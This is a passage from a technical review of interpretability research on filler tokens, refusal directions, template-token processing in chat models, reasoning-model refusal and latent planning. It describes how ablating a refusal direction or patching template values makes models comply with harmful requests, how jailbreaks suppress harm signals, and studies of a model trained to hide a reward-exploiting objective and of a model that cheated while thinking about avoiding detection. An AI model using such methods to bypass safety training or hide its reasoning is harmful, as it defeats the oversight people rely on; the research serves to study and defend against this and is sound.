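A gain of 85 places is large, but the model gives the donor's answer in only about one pair in eight. In the equations, the transplant changed the answer in 34.7% of pairs, usually to a number that belonged to neither problem. The effect is probably limited in part because the answer position can still attend to the target's question, which receives 3–4% of its attention at layer 40 even with filler present. The model may also have retrieved the target's own fact, Kierkegaard's age, at the question's tokens before it reached the filler, which would leave it with two conflicting values.

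The one-fact pairs also included donor problems that the model had answered wrongly, and even a perfect transplant from such a run would not produce the right answer. In pairs where the donor was correct and the target was wrong, the rate of full swaps rose to 22%.

The transplants show that the answer depends on information at the filler positions, but not that this dependence causes the improvement in accuracy. A model could route information through the dots just because they are there, and be no more accurate than it would be without them. The transplants also can't show where the model computed a value. It may retrieve Mozart's age at the word "Mozart" and only store a copy at the dots. Even in the equations, the model could compute *cad* = 79 when it reads the definition, before it reaches the question.

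The next step in that chain, 2 × 79 = 158, is more informative because only the question shows that this product is needed. The product was among the top two numbers at the filler positions in 61% of the equation problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. The model must therefore have computed it at the end of the question or in the filler region.

### A decoder that needs no labels

To draw the maps, the researchers had to know the intermediate values in advance, which an auditor usually doesn't. The idea of finding hidden steps among lower-ranked tokens is older. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used it to recover hidden characters from a small transformer trained on 3SUM. Brauer and colleagues built a decoder for large models that needs no training and no correct answers:

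1. **Save the hidden states.** Record the residual stream at every layer and filler position, for many problems of the same kind.
2. **Apply the logit lens and subtract the average.** In layers 30 to 60, turn each state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Then subtract the token's average probability at that layer and position across all the problems, which removes formatting tokens that are always likely. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens.
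3. **Add up the scores.** Sum each token's scores over all these layers and positions, and keep the top 50 for each problem.
4. **Ask a language model to interpret the list.** A judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the 50 tokens with their scores and guesses what the model was working on.

With *p*<sub>e,l,i</sub>(*w*) for the probability of token *w* in problem *e* at layer *l* and position *i*, and a bar for the average over problems, the second and third steps compute

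$$S_e(w) = \sum_{l=30}^{60} \sum_{i} \Big( p_{e,l,i}(w) - \bar{p}_{l,i}(w) \Big)$$

apart from the tokens that the second step discards. A value that is weak at any one dot can therefore still rank highly if it appears at many.

In one example, the top ten tokens include the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "uranium". The judge isn't given the question, but it can infer from these tokens that the model was adding the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93).

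The table shows how often the decoder found the intermediate value or name in problems that the model answered correctly. In the equations, the target was the middle value, such as 79 in the example. In the first column of percentages, a problem is a success if the target is among the top two numbers or words in the list. In the other two columns, the target must be among the judge's top two guesses. For two-fact addition, both addends must be in the top two.

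| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

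With the better judge, the decoder succeeded in 82–94% of cases. It also worked on the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 with its written reasoning suppressed. In that test, which used no judge, both addends were among the top two numbers in 80.6% of the problems the model solved correctly.

When the middle value of an equation wasn't the top number, the top number was the next value in the chain in 67% of cases and the final answer in another 14%.

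Subtracting the average raised Sonnet's success rate on two-fact addition from 73.8% to 82.4% when the filler was ten dots. But when the filler was counting, subtraction lowered the chance that Haiku's top ten guesses included both addends from 90.6% to 79.1%. The digits were part of the average, so subtracting it removed some of the numbers the decoder was meant to find.

### How much the judge contributes

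On two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, Sonnet raises the success rate from 35.2% to 82.3%. Sonnet could be interpreting the list well or using its own knowledge of chemistry, so Brauer and colleagues changed what the judge received to find out which.

| What Sonnet receives | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Only the numbers in the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list with both addends replaced by random numbers | 39.2% | 28.2% |
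| Another problem's list (ten dots only) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row rules out lucky guesses based on the type of task. The second row shows that the judge's advantage comes entirely from the words, such as the names of elements. From the third row, Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet chooses among numbers in the list rather than supplying its own. That conclusion is too strong for DeepSeek V3, because Sonnet still named both addends in 39% of cases when neither was in the list. It must have worked them out from the remaining tokens, most likely by looking up the elements.

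This matters because the question names the elements. Finding "boron" at a filler position shows only that the model carried over a word from the prompt, since anyone who knows chemistry can infer the atomic number 5 from it. For two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, the 35.2% without a judge is therefore a safer estimate of how often the decoder recovers something the model had to retrieve. It is also a strict estimate, because both addends must be in the top two places. When at least one addend was missing from the top two, the first addend was still somewhere among the numbers in the list in 92.5% of cases and the second in 77.0%.

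The equations give the cleanest result because their variable names are meaningless, so the judge has nothing to look up and adds almost nothing to the score. The middle value that the model had to compute was among the top two numbers in 82% of problems, compared with only 2% for the starting value, which is in the prompt, so the decoder isn't just repeating the question.

### Comparing two kinds of filler in Qwen3-235B

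Baherwani and colleagues approached filler from another direction. They asked why some kinds help Qwen3-235B more than others when it counts the variables in a piece of code. Names of animals help a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers only a little. With 100 filler tokens and ten solved examples, they ran the model with Fibonacci numbers and patched in the residual stream from a run with animals, at all the filler positions but in one layer at a time. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

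$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}}$$

| Patched layer (of 94) | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching all the filler positions at any layer from 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the gap, while patching a single position recovered nothing meaningful. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, but the high recovery at the earliest layers doesn't establish this. At layer 0, the residual stream contains little more than the token itself, so patching all the filler positions there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animals in the prompt. Recovery should be close to 100% whatever the later layers do.

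The decline is more informative. A patch at layer 30 still works fully, so the answer can't depend on anything later positions received from the filler before that layer. A patch at layer 70 doesn't work, so later positions must already have received the information the answer depends on. Most of the transfer from the filler to the answer therefore seems to happen between layers 30 and 70.

They also trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the residual stream, averaged over all filler positions. With five possible answers, chance is 20%. At layer 75, the probe reached 70.0% with animals as filler, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. They found nothing useful with a probe on a single position. All reported accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 problems, so gaps of less than about ten points could be noise. Without filler, accuracy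 rose from 41.3% at layer 45 to 56.7% at layer 60, which also suggests the figures are unstable. The advantage of animal filler is more convincing because it appears at every layer tested from 15 onwards.

The order of the filler also mattered. With 50 animal tokens followed by 50 Fibonacci tokens, the model kept most of the benefit of animal tokens alone. When the Fibonacci tokens came first, it did worse than with Fibonacci tokens alone.

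### Where the two studies agree and differ

Brauer and colleagues keep the filler the same and change the problem, so their transplants test whether the filler positions hold information about a particular problem. Baherwani and colleagues change the filler for the same problem, so their patches carry over everything that differs between the animal and Fibonacci fillers. This may include a better representation of the problem or just a cue that affects how the model responds. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that activations from early layers may steer the later computation without containing its results.

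Both studies find that the useful signal is spread over many positions. They may also agree on layer depth. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer to the question peaks at layer 40 of 61, about two thirds of the way through the model, and in Qwen3-235B the transfer happens roughly between one third and three quarters of the way through.

The two results differ on how much a single position reveals. In DeepSeek V3, the lens could find an addend in most problems at one position and layer, while in Qwen3-235B a probe on a single position found no meaningful signal. This may be because an atomic number is a separate fact that the model can retrieve and store in one place, while a count of variables depends on the entire piece of code. The methods also differ, since the lens looks for an intermediate value and the probe looks for the final answer.

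Results also differ on whether the filler needs to attend to the question. Qwen3-235B's small gain on multiplication survived when the filler could not attend to the question, so it cannot have come from the filler relaying information about the question. The gain also survived with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, where accuracy was 67.0% with normal attention and 67.5% with the question blocked. But Baherwani and colleagues ran these tests on multiplication and their patching on variable counting, so the mechanism may vary by task even within one model. Transplanting filler activations between different variable-counting problems would show whether Qwen3-235B ever stores information about the problem in the filler.

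### What the readouts can miss

In all four tasks that Brauer and colleagues used, the intermediate step is a number or a name, so the vocabulary has tokens for it. A goal or a plan has no such token, although a judge might infer it from related words. The logit lens also can't detect computation in the attention patterns, or in directions of the residual stream that the output matrix ignores. The models had no incentive to conceal their computation, and a model trained to do so might spread it out differently or produce misleading filler. The analysis needs the full hidden states, so outsiders can't repeat it on closed models.

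Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens to examine its own models at positions that resemble filler. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next piece of the word in the last layers. They also told the model to silently count the characters in each line of a text. At the line break after a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41. Without such instructions, the target almost never appeared. The text at these positions is unrelated to the task, as with filler, but the model had been explicitly told to think about something else.

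The same study suggests that such a lens covers only a small part of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for a concept into two parts. One was made up of a few lens directions and accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the other was the remainder. Swapping the small part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore seems to find the part that matters most for what the model can report, but the remainder may matter for other kinds of computation.

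*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the Jacobian lens to concepts that take several tokens to write, and *R-lens* modifies it to work better in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

Natural language autoencoders go further and describe a hidden state in sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the design. One model, the verbaliser, turns the state *h* into a short text *z*, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector *ĥ*(*z*). Training minimises

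$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \cos(\hat{h}(z),\, h)\,\big]$$

so that the text has to contain enough information to recover the direction of *h*. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one example comes from a training task on which the model Claude Mythos Preview cheated. The autoencoder's descriptions of its hidden states mentioned ways to avoid detection, which is the kind of content that a list of numbers and names would not capture.

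Brauer and colleagues suggest autoencoders as a possible next step for filler positions, but exact values may be hard for them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training doesn't penalise a false statement that leads to the same reconstruction. If "adding 77 and 35" and "adding 77 and 36" produced nearly the same vector, training would do little to make the verbaliser produce the true one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and let the autoencoder use several layers and positions at once. Using several positions would suit filler, where a single position often holds only part of the information. They also found that long training can make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks, so an auditor would still need transplants to check whether the model uses what the text describes.

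## Finding where a chat model decides how to respond

Most chat prompts contain no filler, but all of them have a template region, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the end of that region. Researchers studying the choices the model makes around this point have mostly focused on whether it refuses. Refusals are easy to recognise and usually apparent from the first few words.

Decoding the outcome at a position doesn't prove that the model decides there, because it may have decided earlier or may still change the outcome later. A stricter definition requires that changing the state at that position changes the reply, and that changing what later positions read directly from the user's message makes little difference. Most studies test only the first requirement.

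### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues compared how chat models process harmful and harmless instructions. At each token after the instruction, and in each layer, they averaged the residual stream over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

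If the residual stream had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the direction would be the difference, (2, 0). Each combination of position and layer gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best and called it the refusal direction.

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing a direction from the residual stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These opposite effects are strong evidence that the models use this direction to refuse.

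The tests don't show where the decision happens, though. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every position, including the words of the request and of the reply. Removing it would have worked just as well if the decision had happened at the last word of the request. They found the direction at template tokens, which shows the information is decodable there, but other positions may hold it too.

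It is also unclear what the direction represents. The two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them, and averaging over each set does not separate these differences.

### A judgement of harm and a decision to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal using prompts that models get wrong, which are harmful requests they accept and harmless ones they refuse. They examined the last token of the instruction (position 10 in the river example, the question mark) and the last token of the prompt (position 15). At each position, they found the centre of the states for refused harmful requests and the centre for accepted harmless ones, then checked which centre the states for the other prompts were closer to.

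| Prompt | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The states group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by the model's behaviour at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the last instruction token. The last instruction token and the last template token can both attend to the whole request, so the difference must come from what the model computes between them. However, the grouping reflects only the largest differences between states, so the template tokens may still encode the model's judgement of harm in a part of the residual stream that has little effect on the distance between states.

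Zhao and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction, taken from the last instruction token, with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. This is weaker evidence of two separate concepts than it looks, because the directions come from different token positions, where even a single concept could have different directions.

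The more convincing evidence is causal. Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Request | Normal answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
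|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The first row is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a typical first word of a refusal. The refusal direction might leave the model's judgement alone, or it might push the model towards saying "No". In the second row, the model switches from "Certainly" to "No". It would have kept answering "Certainly" if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, so this suggests that the direction promotes words of refusal whatever the model's judgement.

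A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that refuses would decline to answer. The researchers accepted that the direction may be shallow and may bring out the words of refusal more than any concept of declining. The term "refusal decision" may therefore overstate what the last template token holds.

The distinction matters when a model fails to refuse. For some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal was still strong. When they used the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to detect jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests. An auditor who measured only the refusal signal would conclude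 that Qwen2 did not represent the prompts as harmful.

However, *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks can suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts its reply. It proposes fine-tuning that ties the two together at positions in the prompt and the response, so that a judgement of harm is more likely to lead to a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that models refuse much less when the tokens after the instruction are missing. This fits the idea that refusal forms at those tokens, but removing them has the same weakness as deleting punctuation, because it gives the model an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

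### Reading the request through the template

Leong and colleagues come closest to testing both parts of the definition. They studied six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens, so every position in one prompt had a counterpart in the other.

They first measured attention. For each head *h* in layer *l*, they added up the weight that the last position *T* gives to a region *R*, which is either the instruction or the template region, and averaged it over *N* prompts. The attention shift is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts:

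$$\alpha_R(l,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in R} a_{T,i}^{(l,h,n)}, \qquad \delta_R(l,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(l,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(l,h)$$

If a head gives the template region 20% of its attention on harmless requests and 55% on harmful ones, its shift for that region is 0.35. In all six models, some heads moved a large share of their attention to the template region when the request was harmful, and more heads did this than moved the other way. The pattern was reversed for the instruction. One head in layer 17 of Llama 3 8B attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to "assistant" in a harmful one.

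This shows only where attention goes, and some of these heads may just be using the template tokens as a nearby attention sink. To rule that out, Leong and colleagues had to test whether the values at those tokens affect the decision.

They used activation patching on the values and left the attention weights alone. To avoid generating a full reply for every patch, they built a score for compliance from the last position's state in the final layer. Its direction *d* is the average state for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones, and the score is

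$$m(x) = x_T^{(L)} \cdot d$$

In cross-validation, this direction classified 98.7% of requests correctly, averaged over the models. Leong and colleagues then ran each harmful request with the values in one region replaced by those from its harmless partner, and measured how much the score rose:

$$\mathrm{IE}_R = m\big(x_{\text{harmful}} \,\big|\, v_R \leftarrow v_R^{\text{harmless}}\big) - m(x_{\text{harmful}})$$

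While they patched one region, they kept the other region's values from the original run. They left out the last position because patching it would change the score directly. In the river example, they would patch either the ten tokens of the question or positions 11 to 14, then look at how the model's computation at position 15 changes.

Patching the template region in a few important heads raised the compliance score substantially. Patching the instruction had little effect, and in most of the models its effect stayed much smaller even when more heads were patched. The last position can attend to every word of the request, but for this decision it relies mainly on information about the request already stored at the intermediate template tokens.

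The words of the request still matter, since the harmful content can only come from them. But the experiment kept the template values fixed, so the new instruction values couldn't change what the template tokens had collected. The experiment compares two routes to the last position, one directly from the request and one through the template, and the template route carries most of the information.

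The compliance score has the same ambiguity as the refusal direction, since it comes from harmful requests that models usually refuse and harmless ones that they usually accept. Leong and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on complete replies, replacing template values with those from harmless requests throughout generation. Models then complied with many harmful requests that they would normally refuse. They complied about as often as under specialised jailbreaks, and more often in the case of the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks best. Because the text of the request was unchanged, this is good evidence that refusal in these models depends on the template positions.

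Leong and colleagues also studied how jailbreaks affect these positions in Llama 3 8B, using a probe at each layer. When an attack failed, the share of states that the probes classed as harmful was low in early layers and rose sharply in the middle layers, especially from the word "assistant" to the final line break. When an attack succeeded, the share rose only a little. The strong harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found under some jailbreaks is compatible with this, because they measured it at the last instruction token, before the template region. A request can register as harmful there without doing so at the template tokens. Leong and colleagues' probes may also respond mainly to refusal, because their training data can't separate it from harm.

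### Moving the check into the response

If a model checks for harm mainly at the template, an attack has to get past only one stretch of tokens. Leong and colleagues tried extending the check to the reply. Their probes from the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, which they had trained on template tokens, could also recognise harmful content in the first 50 tokens of a response. They applied such a probe to each new token and, whenever the reading passed a threshold, added the probe's own direction to the state:

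$$x_i^{(l)} \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i^{(l)} + \alpha\, d^{(l)} & \text{if } x_i^{(l)} \cdot d^{(l)} > \lambda \\ x_i^{(l)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* points from harmless towards harmful, *λ* is the threshold and *α* sets how much to add. The addition strengthens a harm signal that would otherwise fade during a successful attack, and the model then tends to refuse partway through. The table shows how often three jailbreaks succeeded. AIM is a fixed prompt written by hand, AmpleGCG generates strings to append to a request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

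| Model | Attack | Success without the repair | Success with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

These are large reductions, but a developer also needs to know how often the method triggers on harmless replies. Attack success doesn't measure this, since a system that refused everything would also have zeros in the last column. The harm signal is weak during a successful attack, so the threshold has to be fairly low, which makes triggering on harmless replies more likely.

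The repair shows that reusing a harm signal from the template during the reply changes the outcome, but it adds little evidence about where the model decides how to respond. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it leaves the model's weights, and so its reliance on the template, unchanged. They don't claim that every chat model has this weakness.

### What chat training changes at template tokens

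Another approach compares a chat model with the base model it was trained from, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using residual streams from layer 13, in the middle of the model.

Their tool, a crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features for the two models. On each token, only a small number of features are active. Feature *j* has a single strength *f*<sub>j</sub> but a separate direction in each model, and the crosscoder learns to rebuild both states from the same strengths:

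$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Chat training may have created a feature if the feature's direction has almost no length in the base model but a substantial length in the chat model. Earlier crosscoders often produced such features by mistake, because their training penalised the length of directions and could shrink a useful base-model direction to zero. Minder and colleagues removed most of these false cases by replacing this penalty with a fixed limit on the average number of active features per token.

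Of the features that remained specific to the chat model, 40% were active mainly on template tokens. Chat training may put much of the model's new behaviour there. A more mundane explanation is that turn markers have little meaning for a base model, so learning to use them requires new features, including some that only represent whose turn it is. The percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

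Minder and colleagues followed it with a causal test on 512 conversations. They ran both models on the same text, which included replies by the chat model. At layer 13, they replaced the chat model's states with the base model's at every token except the template tokens, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own, using the KL divergence:

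$$D = \sum_w p_{\text{mixed}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{mixed}}(w)}{p_{\text{chat}}(w)}$$

where *w* runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the predictions are identical. With the chat model's states at the template tokens only, *D* was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens. They left out the first token because the model predicts it at the last template token, where the chat model's state was intact.

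These figures need to be compared with a baseline, the value of *D* when every state comes from the base model. Minder and colleagues give this baseline only in a chart, but their other results allow an estimate. On the early tokens, restoring the template states reduced *D* by as much as, or slightly more than, adding the more chat-specific half of the features they compared, which cut *D* by 50%. The baseline for those tokens must therefore be about 1.0 or slightly higher. Over whole replies, they report divergences less than a third as large, so the baseline there should be roughly 0.34 or lower.

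| What the chat model's later layers receive | Gap left, tokens 2–10 | Gap left, whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base states everywhere | 100% | 100% |
| Chat states at template tokens, base states elsewhere | About 50% (estimate) | About 70% (estimate) |
| Base states plus everything the crosscoder found | 22% | 41% |

A few template tokens account for about half the difference between the models at the start of a reply, but for much less over the whole reply. The rest must come from what chat training changes at the user's words, at the tokens of the reply, or both.

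The test also doesn't show what the template states contribute. They might encode the model's decision about this particular request, or a constant signal, absent from the base model's states, that the assistant is about to speak. Inserting template states from a different conversation would distinguish these possibilities, as it does for attention sinks. Restoring the states at the same number of ordinary tokens would show whether the effect is specific to template tokens.

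### Choices other than refusal

Some of the chat-specific features respond to particular kinds of request, so some differences between the models depend on what the user asks. One feature peaked at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model's own experiences. Others respond to false statements by the user, jokes, requests for a summary or the requested length of the answer. All of these affect the manner of a reply as well as its content. Minder and colleagues also found several refusal features with different triggers, such as stereotypes or dangerous instructions. A single refusal direction may therefore be a final step shared by several kinds of judgement.

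Three studies connected with Anthropic look for broader properties near the same place, though they don't all measure the same tokens. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Some features active at the "Assistant" marker, before the reply began, were related to this hidden objective. *Persona Vectors* (2025) finds directions for traits such as sycophancy by averaging activations over the tokens of replies. It then uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict how strongly the reply will show the trait. Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts derives its directions from stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and measures them at the colon after "Assistant", among other places.

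These results suggest that the marker holds more than a choice between answering and refusing, but they mainly show what can be decoded there. Steering a model with a persona vector changes its character, but the steering acts while the model is writing its reply, so it doesn't show that the prompt's last token had already set that character. The same token may also hold plans for the wording of the response, which need different tests.

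### When the model reasons before it answers

Most of this evidence comes from small models that answer immediately. The largest model that Leong and colleagues tested had 9 billion parameters, and Minder and colleagues ran the template experiment on one with 2 billion. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but their tests don't show where the decision happens. A model that answers immediately also has to decide early, because its first word often commits it to a refusal or an answer, whereas a reasoning model can write hundreds of tokens first.

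Reasoning models have two relevant template regions, one before the reasoning and one between the reasoning and the answer, where a closing marker and line breaks end the chain of thought. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied the second in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a linear probe to estimate the probability of refusal from the last layer's state at the final token, using 256 examples of refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations. They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

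In models that often complied with harmful requests, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into smaller Qwen and Llama models, this probability rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same level as in safer models. It then fell abruptly at the closing template tokens. In models that usually refused, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, it barely fell at those tokens and sometimes rose. Yin and colleagues conclude that the less safe models recognise the harm and intend to refuse until the last few tokens, when something suppresses the intention.

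The probe's training data don't separate harm from refusal, so the high readings during the reasoning may show only that the model has recognised a harmful topic. If so, the model had no intention to refuse that the last tokens could suppress. The fall could instead mark the point where the state switches from describing the request to preparing the answer, similar to the change Zhao and colleagues found between the last instruction token and the last template token. Yin and colleagues note that harmless requests show no such fall at the same closing tokens, but the probability for those requests is already low and has little room to fall.

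They then looked for the attention heads behind the drop. They applied the probe to each head's separate contribution at the closing tokens and found a few heads, mostly in deeper layers, that pushed strongly against refusal. To test whether such heads cause the drop in refusal, they disabled 3% of the heads, which brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. This shows that the heads affect refusal, but not that they act only at the closing tokens, because scaling down a head changes its output at every position. They also used the probe to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 1.7% of the available safety data with the largest drop improved safety about as much as fine-tuning on all of it.

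Cutting the reasoning short and inserting the closing marker made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so the reasoning itself influences the outcome, at least in these models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the 2026 version of work by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), also found that the chain of thought causally affects whether the model refuses, in four reasoning models. An earlier paper from this line of work, *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, examined the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 and located the decision within the chain of thought, not at the boundary between prompt and response. A direction in the states of the reasoning tokens predicted refusal and matched cautious wording in the text. Removing this direction made the model comply more often.

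The decision may still come early in the reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) describes SafeThink, a method that monitors the reasoning and inserts a short reminder to think safely when the reasoning turns harmful. The reminder was needed only in the first few steps. Classifiers can also often predict from the first token's state, before any visible reasoning, whether a reasoning model will refuse. But they may only be detecting how harmful the request is, which would predict refusal even if the model decided much later.

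These results fit together if the template before the reasoning sets a strong tendency, the first steps of reasoning can confirm or reverse it, and the closing template turns the result into a response. No single experiment has tested all three stages in one model. Such a test would need pairs of runs on the same request, one ending in a refusal and one in an answer. Sampling can produce these pairs when a model is inconsistent. Both runs have the same prompt and therefore the same states in the first template region, so any difference in outcome must arise later. A researcher could then replace the opening reasoning steps in one run with those from the other and let the model continue. If the outcome changed to match the run those steps came from, the model would have decided whether to refuse by the end of them.

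To test the closing template, the researcher would keep the full reasoning from one run and replace only the closing tokens' keys and values with those from the other run. The first word of the answer would have to be predicted at a position after the patched ones, as in the test by Leong and colleagues. If the outcome changed, the model would depend on the information collected at those tokens. If it didn't, the model could be using the reasoning directly, and the closing tokens would be only one of several places where the decision is stored.

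## Testing whether a response is planned at a line break or turn boundary

A model can decide whether to refuse without preparing more than the first few words of its reply. It is harder to test whether a model prepares later parts, such as the word that will end a line of verse. Information about those parts may be decodable at a line break just because the text so far makes them likely.

Latent planning means that a model represents later output and uses that representation to steer the tokens that lead there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent Austin at the word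 "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be only forward planning, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it represented Austin.

### Preparation and coincidence

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, offer two explanations for why a state might contain information about later text. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because it will be useful at later positions. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to be useful for later ones. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers even though the model doesn't have to plan them.

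Ordinary training encourages both. If *ℓ*<sub>t</sub> is the loss on the token after position *t*, and *L* is the sum of these losses, the training signal for the state *h*<sub>t</sub> has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_t} + \sum_{s>t} \frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_t}$$

The sum on the right rewards the state for helping later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without it, which they call myopic training, and compared them with ordinary models. On natural text, the performance gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, so most of the forward-looking information in them is probably breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. But the gap is an average over a whole model, so it can't show whether a particular line break holds a plan.

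Chat training leaves the prompt out of the loss, so only the sum on the right remains at template positions 11 to 14 of the river example. Information about the response at those positions therefore isn't there to predict the next token. It may be a by-product of earlier training, in which the model learned to gather context at every token. At position 15, which predicts the first word of the reply, both explanations apply in full.

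### Two ways to finish a couplet

Rhyming verse makes a good test because the first line sets the rhyme sound long before the model has to produce the rhyming word. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If the model planned this line, it would represent "rabbit" before starting it and generate words that lead there. Without planning, the rhyme would affect only the choice of the last word.

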